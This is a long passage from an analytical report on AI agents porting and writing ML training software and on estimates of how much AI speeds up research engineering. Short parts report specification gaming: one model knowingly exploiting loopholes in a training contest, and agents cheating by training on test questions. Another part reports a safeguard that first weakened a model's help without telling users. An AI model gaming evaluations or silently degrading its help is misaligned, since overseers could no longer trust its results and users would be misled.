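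No single change accounts for this. In MiniMax M3's mixture-of-experts layers, every token uses one shared sub-network, which the first version ran separately from the others. Adding it to the same batch of multiplications as the others raised output by 30.2% for a single request but only 5.6% for 128 simultaneous requests, because a busy chip wastes less time between kernels. In another case, the engineers sped up a kernel by as much as 48.9%, but the whole service became only about 3.3% faster.

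Some of the work was adapting data layouts. The model selects blocks of 128 tokens from its cache, while AMD's fast attention kernel reads pages of 16 tokens. The engineers translated each block number into eight page numbers instead of copying the data into a new arrangement. Together with a few related changes, this raised output by 6 to 7%.

The worst bugs made the model's answers wrong without affecting speed. When one group of chips processed prompts and passed the cache to another group, the software assumed that every layer stored its cache in the same way as the first, but MiniMax M3 uses three different arrangements. The transfers finished and throughput looked normal, but the model answered only about 0.08% of the GSM8K problems correctly. On the older MI300X, a misread 8-bit format reduced the score to about 1%, and the fix raised it to about 96%. An agent optimizing only for throughput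 would have accepted both faulty versions.

The post thanks more than two dozen engineers by name and doesn't mention agents, but at least one of the changes involved them. Shan and colleagues list support for speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them, among the contributions of their team and its agents. It is unknown how much of the rest agents wrote.

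The tuning seems to have taken weeks. AMD (2026) describes parallel work on its own serving program as a race with Nvidia during roughly the first month after the model's release. That is much slower than Anthropic's three days, but the goal was more ambitious.

### Meta's training port

Training a model on a new chip takes more work than serving it. Every kernel needs a backward pass, and the optimiser (the program that updates the parameters) has to run well too. The chips also exchange data constantly, so slow communication holds up all of them. Researchers train many experimental versions of a model before they choose one, so engineers can't tune the software for each version.

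Zhang and colleagues at Meta dealt with all of this for models that recommend posts and advertisements. These models combine very large tables of users and items with layers that increasingly resemble transformers. Meta moved the models' training from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X, a lower-power version of the MI355X, and now uses tens of thousands of the AMD chips in production.

The translated code ran, but it needed changes at almost every level:

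- **Communication.** AMD's library for exchanging data between chips was at first half as fast as Nvidia's. One of its message formats wrote 128 bytes at a time, which AMD's 64-byte cache lines split in two. A new format puts 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag in a single line, which doubled the speed of some exchanges. After this and other changes, the library was 10–15% behind Nvidia's.
- **Optimiser.** Meta uses an optimiser called Shampoo, which regularly has to break large matrices down into their eigenvectors. The engineers rewrote part of AMD's routine for this and reached roughly the B200's speed.
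- **Shared counters.** The MI350X consists of eight compute dies, each with its own cache, so it is slow when thousands of threads add to the same number. In a kernel that checks table entries, the engineers had each block of threads compute its own total before adding it to the shared one. With 10% of the entries invalid, the time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.
- **Memory.** The MI350X has 1.6 times as much memory as the B200. Larger batches, less recomputation and a better placement of the tables made one model 1.26 times as fast. With the kernel improvements, the total gain over the direct port was 1.5 times.

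Meta then wrote down its tuning methods as instructions for agents. In the backward pass of one attention kernel, an agent recognised that many threads were adding to the same numbers and rewrote the kernel to avoid this. The change cut the running time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and made training of the whole model 25% faster. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents succeeded on more than 80% of several dozen production kernels and reduced development time about tenfold, with nearly expert-level results. These kernels belonged to a long tail that Meta's specialists had no time to tune by hand, so some might have stayed slow without the agents.

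Across ten production models, AMD's MI350X chips averaged 101% of the B200's training speed, ranging from 82% to 130%. The comparison somewhat favours AMD, because Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts but limits its B200s to 750 instead of the usual 1,000. Matrix multiplication still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the AMD chips, partly because they lack a number format the models use and emulate it with three 16-bit multiplications.

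Zhang and colleagues mention agents for fixing builds, writing shims and tuning kernels, but not for the communication library or the optimiser. They don't say how long the port took. Meta began using AMD chips for inference in 2024, and their paper on training, published in October 2026, has 58 authors. They report that they have also optimised language-model training on more than 2,000 of the chips, but they leave the details for later work.

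### From PyTorch to JAX

Researchers have measured agents more systematically on ports between frameworks. A PyTorch model usually keeps its parameters inside objects that change as the program runs. JAX is designed for functions that take the parameters as inputs and return new values, so an agent has to reorganise the program as well as translate it. The frameworks also differ in their default precision and in how they pad inputs.

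Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, tested how much an agent gains from running the original PyTorch code. Their system, built at Google, runs the PyTorch module on random inputs and saves the weights, inputs and outputs. It then gives the agent a few example translations and has it revise the JAX version until its outputs match the saved ones.

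With a simple prompt, the agent correctly translated one of 11 neural-network modules. Detailed instructions and repeated debugging raised this to three, and adding example translations and saved outputs raised it to ten. Without the saved outputs, the agent often wrote code that compiled but computed something different from the original.

The system also ported ten complete repositories, with people making one or two small edits to guide the agent. Evaluators found full numerical agreement in four, including OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. The lowest agreement was 57%, for an object-detection model from Facebook. The saved outputs cover only the forward pass, so these results don't show whether the ported models would train correctly.

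Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-BENCH*, did test training. They gave agents 63 PyTorch repositories, 45 for training and 18 for serving, with a limit of three hours and one Nvidia H100 for each. The agents had to rewrite everything in JAX, including the code that converts the saved weights. The graders removed PyTorch from the test machine, so an agent couldn't pass by quietly calling the original. The score is

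R = s × (n + b) / 2,

where s is the share of structural checks passed, n measures how closely individual calculations match the original, and b does the same for complete training or serving runs.

The best of twenty ordinary combinations of agent and model, OpenCode with Claude Opus 5, scored 0.676, compared with 0.980 for a reference solution. It scored higher on training (0.747) than on serving (0.499). The scores measure degree of similarity, so 0.676 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the ports were ready to use.

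Ordinary agents could run the original program at any time, but they didn't use it systematically. Feng and colleagues built TwinHarness, which repeatedly compares the port with the original, lists the differences and has the agent fix them. It raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 5 from 0.649 to 0.723. The table shows how many of the 63 ports had each kind of error, averaged over three runs.

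| Error | Claude Code | With TwinHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text or cache contents differ | 29.7 | 23 |
| Parameters have the wrong structure | 28.7 | 30 |
| Values specific to the training method differ | 17.0 | 15 |
| Required output is missing | 13.3 | 15 |
| Dimensions are wrong | 7.3 | 1 |
| Ordinary outputs or loss differ | 2.7 | 4 |
| Gradients differ | 1.7 | 0 |

TwinHarness nearly eliminated wrong dimensions, which are easy to see when both programs run side by side. It didn't help with errors in parameter structure, where the agent has to follow the task's convention exactly. The low numbers for gradient errors may understate how common they are, because a port that crashes earlier never reaches the gradient check.

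Giving an agent more time without systematic comparison could make a port worse. When Feng and colleagues told OpenCode to continue for another round, its average score fell from 0.676 to 0.628, and 22 of the 63 ports got worse. With TwinHarness, only two ports got worse. Stronger models have come out since Opus 5, but they could still break something that already worked.

### What carries over to a new architecture

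Inventors of a new architecture will probably write their first version in PyTorch on Nvidia chips, and a lab may want to train it in JAX on TPUs. That is an ordinary port, so the evidence on porting applies directly once the first version is correct. A lab that has already moved its transformer to a chip can reuse most of its fixes to the build, the communication library and the data layouts when it brings a new design there, because those fixes depend mostly on the chip. The instructions that Meta wrote for its agents also carry over.

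A team building a new architecture could detect even hidden cache errors like those in MiniMax M3. It could train a small model with the slow reference code, load the weights into the fast system and check that both give the same answers. This requires a small training run but no published benchmark score.

When engineers move working software to another chip, its existing speed gives them a target, which they lack when building for a new architecture. Meta could tell that AMD's communication library was too slow because Nvidia's was twice as fast on the same task. With a new architecture, engineers can calculate the chip's limits, but they can't easily tell whether a slow result comes from poor software or from the architecture itself.

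The original program also stays the same while an agent ports it. A new architecture keeps changing as its inventors learn from experiments, and each change can make finished kernels and training code obsolete. If an agent needs three days to adapt the software to each change, ten successive changes take a month, not counting the experiments that prompt them. Anthropic's three-day result is therefore most informative about a late stage of the rebuild, when the design has settled and a lab wants to run it on every kind of chip it owns.

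## Writing training code and data pipelines

A port begins with software that already trains or runs a model. The inventors of a new architecture usually have much less, perhaps a script that trains a small version on a few chips. To train a large version, they need training code that keeps thousands of chips working on the same model for weeks. They also need a data pipeline to supply the text or other material the model learns from.

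### The parts of training code

A training program for one chip takes a few hundred lines of PyTorch, but a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 GB, and an Nvidia B200 chip has about 180 GB.

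One solution is to store a different slice of these numbers on each chip and fetch the others when a layer needs them. This works for almost any architecture, because the code doesn't depend on what the parameters do. Another is to give each group of chips a few layers and pass small batches from group to group, as on an assembly line. The last group has to wait for the first batch to arrive, and the first group has nothing to do while the others finish. With p groups and m batches, each group is idle for a share

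(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

of the time, or 18% for 8 groups and 32 batches.

The formula applies only when every group takes equally long. If a new architecture repeats some layers more often for harder inputs, the groups take different amounts of time and engineers need a different schedule. A design with a fixed-size summary, like Mamba, causes another problem when several chips share one long text. Each chip needs the summary from the chip before it, so a simple program would make them work one after another. The optimiser may also need changes, since learning rates and starting values tuned for the transformer may not suit another design.

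### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides an unusually detailed public history of people and agents improving the same training code. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until its error on unseen text falls to a fixed value, and the fastest program holds the record. Each new record builds on the code of earlier ones. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, about a 31-fold speedup.

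The table sorts these changes by where the idea came from. The factors multiply to give the total.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | Using the FlashAttention-3 library | 6.7× |
| Adapted with significant changes | Skip connections borrowed from the U-Net design | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | The Muon optimiser | 1.6× |

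A second classification rates how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading PyTorch or changing the batch size during training, made the code about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining speedup of about 1.5 times. One analyst made both classifications with Claude Code's help, so the boundaries between categories are rough.

By April 2026, four of the records credited an AI agent:

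- Hiverge's agent improved the communication between chips and the gating of some connections in the model.
- Intology's Locus joined the steps of the error calculation into one kernel.
- Aster Lab's agent improved a kernel's memory access.
- Dualverse AI's Station raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter texts. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

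All four agent records imported or adapted existing ideas, and none was deep. But recent human records look much the same, so these four cases can't show that agents are less inventive than people. Each of the four also credits a person, and the teams didn't disclose how much compute they used.

Shallow improvements may be enough early in a rebuild. Imported and adapted ideas together made the speedrun's code about 20 times faster. A new architecture's first training script will probably lack many standard improvements, and an agent could add those that still apply.

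*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, counts five AI-credited records in the contest by August and finds no clear acceleration in its pace. Progress became more regular from September 2025, and some of it may reflect AI use that contestants didn't report.

Researchers also tested agents directly, starting them from a record of about 86 seconds and spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Interviews with two leading contestants suggest that people need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so they would have achieved more on this budget. Experiments on the chips accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

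### What agents do with more time

A separate track of the speedrun fixes the model, data and architecture, and measures how many training steps a program needs to reach the target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks in May, making about 10,000 training runs and using 14,000 hours of chip time. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

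The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining published methods. In one stage, Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, and neither agent got any of its ideas to work. People intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check on progress. Claude Code sometimes stopped and waited for instructions, losing about 22 hours in its first run, while Codex kept working but sometimes spent hours on the same settings.

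When the agents tried a new optimiser, they did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate first, so they may have rejected methods that would have worked. They could wrongly reject a new architecture in the same way, because it has to beat a transformer that people have spent years tuning.

Newer models have improved quickly on this track. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models that started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to a human record of 2,600, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

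In another training contest, which uses the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Fable found a way to cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement with the same budget. But Fable exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work. Training code is therefore open to the same kind of cheating as kernels.

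### Research-engineering tests and reproducing papers

In earlier tests, agents worked on separate engineering problems instead of one long contest. *RE-Bench*, which METR released in late 2024, has seven tasks, such as speeding up a program that fine-tunes a language model. For comparison, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, 24% of which matched or beat a strong reference solution. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

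PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests work that is closer to a rebuild. It asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were pursuing PhDs earned 41% after 48 hours.

A benchmark from June 2025 tested agents on smaller steps of the speedrun by giving them the code for one record and asking them to reproduce the next improvement. Without hints, they recovered no more than 20% of the human speedup, and pseudocode helped them more than a description in words. Those agents used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Pseudocode probably still helps, and the inventors of an architecture can easily write it.

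Several successors test longer or broader work. CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published results using the original code and data, no longer separates the best models by accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, 2026) reports that people with agents reproduced results about twice as fast as people without them. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts ran out of time. But running existing code is much easier than implementing an architecture from a paper. InnovatorBench removes a paper's main innovation from its code, and the agent then tries to come up with something better (PaperNotes, *InnovatorBench*).

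*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for chips. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

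The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When the research design was criticised in reviews, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two projects are a small sample. Still, the results fit a rebuild in which agents can write most of the training code but people have to notice when an experiment can't answer the research question.

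### Faults that appear only at scale

Code that works on eight GPUs can fail on thousands. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a test on eight GPUs would be interrupted about once every nine months.

Training code therefore saves its progress regularly. If saving takes S minutes and failures come F minutes apart on average, the interval that wastes the least time is about

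√(2 × S × F).

If each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every 186 minutes, the code should save about every 19 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then take up roughly 10% of the time. This share would be higher for an architecture with more to save.

Mistakes in the program itself can be harder to find. Suppose one chip processes 100 tokens with an average error of 2, and another processes 900 tokens with an average error of 3. The average over all the tokens is 2.9, but a program that averages the two chips' results gets 2.5 because it gives the first chip's tokens too much weight. The program is correct on a single chip, so a test there would not reveal the mistake. Widely used training libraries contained a closely related mistake until late 2024.

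New architectures can add problems. If the model repeats a layer three times on one chip and five times on another, and the chips exchange data after each repetition, the second chip waits forever for a fourth exchange. Large arrays can also break a kernel that counts positions with 32-bit integers, which have a maximum of about 2.1 billion. For example, a table of scores for 20,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 131,072 has 2.6 billion entries.

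Agents can write small tests for many of these errors, because two chips are enough to reveal the wrong average or the endless wait. Other faults appear only in the full run. A chip may occasionally return wrong numbers without stopping, or training may become unstable only after tens of thousands of steps. The agent can't reproduce these faults on a small machine, so it needs a large cluster to test each attempted repair.

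Public evidence on agents at this scale comes mainly from the companies that sell them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small model that speeds up text generation. OpenAI also said Sol helped with the later training of another model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Neither case involved the first large training run of a new architecture. In its account of its AMD port, Meta doesn't credit agents with the communication library, where many faults of this kind arise.

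Outside labs may also get less help from coding agents than the companies that build the models do. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described new limits on requests about frontier model development. The limits covered pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design (quoted in Willison, 2026). One reason Anthropic gave was that recent models can speed up their own development. The first version of the safeguard could weaken Claude's help without telling the user. Anthropic later changed it, and it now openly passes such requests to an Opus model. A small lab could use another company's model or an open one, but it might have to accept a weaker agent for the hardest part of the training code.

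### Writing a data pipeline and choosing the data

A language model's data pipeline extracts text from web pages, filters it, removes repeated pages, mixes the sources and cuts the text into tokens. Much of this carries over to any architecture that processes text, but some of the last steps can change. For example, engineers often pack several short documents into one sequence to save space. A transformer then needs a mask that stops attention from crossing between documents, while a model that keeps a running summary has to reset that summary at each boundary.

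Removing near-duplicates is typical of the part that agents can write and test. One common method breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words and compares small samples of them. Hugging Face used it for FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens that it released in 2024. With FineWeb's settings, if two pages share a fraction s of their runs, the program matches them with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

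One deduplication method has a 77% chance of flagging two pages as duplicates when they share three-quarters of their runs of words, but only a 5% chance when they share half. An agent can check its deduplication program by planting duplicates and counting how many the program finds.

Such a check can't show whether removing the duplicates helps the model. FineWeb's developers expected removing repeated pages across all their web crawls to improve the data, but it did not. In one old crawl, the 10% of the text that remained was worse for training than the 90% they had removed. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked better. The developers discovered this by training small models on different versions of the data. Over the whole project, they trained more than 70 such models, using about 80,000 hours of chip time.

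Agents might write the code for each of those versions in minutes, but someone still has to train a model on each one. Choices that suit the transformer may also be wrong for a new architecture. For example, if a design learns from a thousandth of the usual text, a filter that lets through some poor pages could do more damage because each page has more influence.

There is little measured evidence on agents building complete pretraining pipelines. In the speedrun tests, GPT-5.5 profiled the training program and rewrote its data loader, which the maintainer called the "coolest" of its changes. The rewrite made training about 0.4% faster but did not affect the choice of training text.

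PostTrainBench comes closer to testing the choice of data. Agents get ten hours on one H100 to improve a small language model's scores on a set of tests, and they have to find or create the training examples themselves. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. In early 2026, the best agent's models averaged about 23%, compared with 51% for versions trained by the models' own developers, who had far more time and chips. The agents have since improved.

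The agents in the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied had a similar weakness. They proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, then rejected them after experiments on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The reviewers criticised these choices as unprincipled. An agent that chose data for a new architecture this way could make a good design look bad without causing any error in the training code.

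### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab, wants to train models with much less data and computing power. Co-founder Aidan Smith said the company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the lab raised $1 billion in October 2026, about a year after it was founded and with no product on sale.

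Barber attributes part of its success with investors to a demonstration of a megakernel framework. A megakernel joins many of a model's operations into one program, so the chip doesn't have to start a new kernel for each one. The framework efficiently handled both the forward and backward passes that training requires, and the demonstration ran the video game Doom at the same time.

The lab had only 11 people in January, when it was two months old, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026). It had about two dozen in October, according to Rojas's *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (2026). Even if all of them had worked there from the start, everything the lab did, including its research, would have taken about 22 person-years, so the framework must have taken less than that.

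But the founders had already solved parts of the problem before they started the lab. *Better Wings*, a page by GV, one of the investors, notes that co-founder Ben Spector did doctoral work at Stanford under Chris Ré, co-author of *Retire the Abstractions*. There he led work on ThunderKittens, a library for writing fast kernels, in 2024 and on a megakernel for a small Llama model in 2025.

Public accounts of the framework don't cover how much of it agents wrote, how long it took or how fast it trains a large model on many chips. The framework is good evidence that a small expert team can build its own training software in under a year, but it doesn't show how long the same team would have needed without agents. Barber adds that someone immediately published an open-source imitation, which he attributes to how easily people can now turn an idea into code with a prompt. He doesn't compare the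 imitation's speed with the original's.

The lab may also have to replace some of what it has built. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the lab is considering several ideas, including new measures of error and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. A new measure of error might need only a small change to the framework. A replacement for gradient descent would need new training code, since it might not use a backward pass.

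## How much faster AI research engineers now work

Nobody knows how long Flapping Airplanes would have needed to build its framework without agents. Most claims that AI has made engineers faster similarly depend on an estimate of what would have happened without it. The usual measure is uplift, which is the amount a person or team achieves in a given time with AI divided by the amount they would achieve without it. Estimates for software engineers and AI researchers since 2025 range from about 0.8, which is a slowdown, to 12. Much of that range comes from measuring different things.

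### Four quantities

A figure for uplift may refer to any of these:

- the time AI saves on a chosen task
- the amount of code a person produces
- the value of a person's work
- the pace of a lab's progress

Each is usually larger than the one below it.

Agents can save a lot of time on selected tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting that caused the crashes, which would usually take two to three days. But agents speed up some other coding less. If an agent speeds up half of an engineer's coding tenfold and the other half twofold, four hours of coding take 1.2 hours, an overall speedup of 3.3 times. Code output can grow more than coding speed if engineers also spend more of the day coding.

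Agents increase the amount of code more than its value, because they often write more lines for the same function and because people ask them for programs that were never worth writing by hand. Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. A lab's progress also depends on chips for experiments and training, so it usually speeds up less than the lab's people do.

METR (2026) gives a more exact reason why time savings can mislead. It separates old tasks, which a person would have done before AI was available, from new tasks, which the person does now:

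uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose AI lets an engineer finish their old eight-hour day's work in six hours, an uplift of 1.33. The engineer then changes what they work on, adding an interactive dashboard that agents can build quickly. The new eight-hour day's work would take 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. The uplift in value is at least 1.33, because the engineer could have done a third more of the old work. It is at most 2.5, because someone with 20 hours and no AI could have done the same tasks or picked more useful ones. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call work "Cadillac tasks" when the uplift on new tasks greatly exceeds the uplift in value.

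### The 2025 trial

METR's first randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured how long developers took on tasks they had chosen before they knew whether they could use AI. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

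The developers listed 246 bug fixes, new features and other real tasks, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use it. If they could, they were free to pick any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

(average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

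after an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. Earlier field studies had often counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase without more work getting done.

AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

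The slowdown result is out of date, because the models were much weaker than today's and more than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. The gap between how much the developers thought AI helped them and its measured effect still matters, because many later estimates rely on people's own judgments of how much AI helps them.

### Why the follow-up was unreliable

In August 2025, METR began a second trial in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. In February 2026, METR judged these data unreliable and said it was redesigning the study (METR, 2026).

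The main problem was that fewer developers were willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20.

This makes the measured saving too small. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts 80 of them to nine hours and the other 20 to one hour. The saving across all the tasks is 26%. If the developer withholds the 20 tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures only 10%.

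METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task took. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate, but considered the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about how much they gained from AI, which avoided the problem of persuading people to work without it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value produced without AI.

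The lower figures for value fit METR's inequality, but both kinds of answer may be too high. Respondents estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of about 1.3 in March 2025, during the period when the trial measured a slowdown. The results could both be correct, since the survey covered different people and a different quantity, but the comparison is still a reason for caution.

Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

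### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt was more sceptical in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In April he guessed that AI was worth about as much as having everyone at Anthropic work 1.55 times as fast.

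Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that the increase in code implies an uplift of more than 2. He divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and combines them with a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is

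U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.83, so AI would be as useful as making each researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. That is more useful than having 2.83 times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate with each other.

Cobb-Douglas assumes that code can replace other work to a certain degree. Kwa also tried a more general formula in which a number σ sets how easily one can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, extra code is almost useless unless the other work keeps up. When σ is large, a researcher can make up for less thinking or discussion by writing more code. If g is the gain in code per hour of coding, then

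U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)), and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

The table gives the results when M = 8 and β = 0.5.

| σ | Gain in code per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers spend little time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, and they spend the time they save on other work. If σ is high, they code almost all day, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. The effects cancel partly by luck, because they cancel best when the amount of code has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

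The formula also rules out σ = 0, where other work is a strict bottleneck. Even if coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their day on it could only double their other work, so they would have no reason to more than double their code.

The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he says he is very unsure of it. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is exactly 2.

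### Objections to Kwa's estimate

Kwa gives several reasons why the code figure may exaggerate the gain. Agents probably speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, and allowing for this lowers his estimate of the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. Agents may also write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If this factor is 1.83 at Anthropic, the increase in code after correcting for length is about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

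Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His overall guess for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

His colleague Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush estimates that useful code has grown by only about 2.5 times, assuming that AI code is 1.5 times as long and that roughly half of it has very little value. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

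Readers of Kwa's post noted that much of Anthropic's new code may belong to products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but don't directly advance research. One reader who uses agents at work said that coding was no longer the main limit, because good product ideas came no more often than before. Another questioned Kwa's assumption that researchers divide their time well. An eightfold increase in code could mean that code easily replaces other work, or that people are writing more of it than is useful.

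People outside Anthropic cannot easily answer that last objection. The company could compare the length of AI-written and human-written programs with the same function, and separate research code from product code. Until it publishes such an analysis, an uplift of 2 to 3 times is a reasonable reading of the eightfold figure, but 1.5 times is still possible.

### From faster people to a faster lab

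Even a large uplift for researchers translates into a smaller one for the lab. Greenblatt estimates the pace of algorithmic research as

(people's speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Greenblatt estimates that if people work four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast. Using Kwa's figure of 2.83 for people's speed instead of four, the same method gives about 1.5. The exponents in this calculation are rough, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent on people's speed.

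The most direct evidence on a lab's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

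METR relied partly on an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

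METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, for example, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

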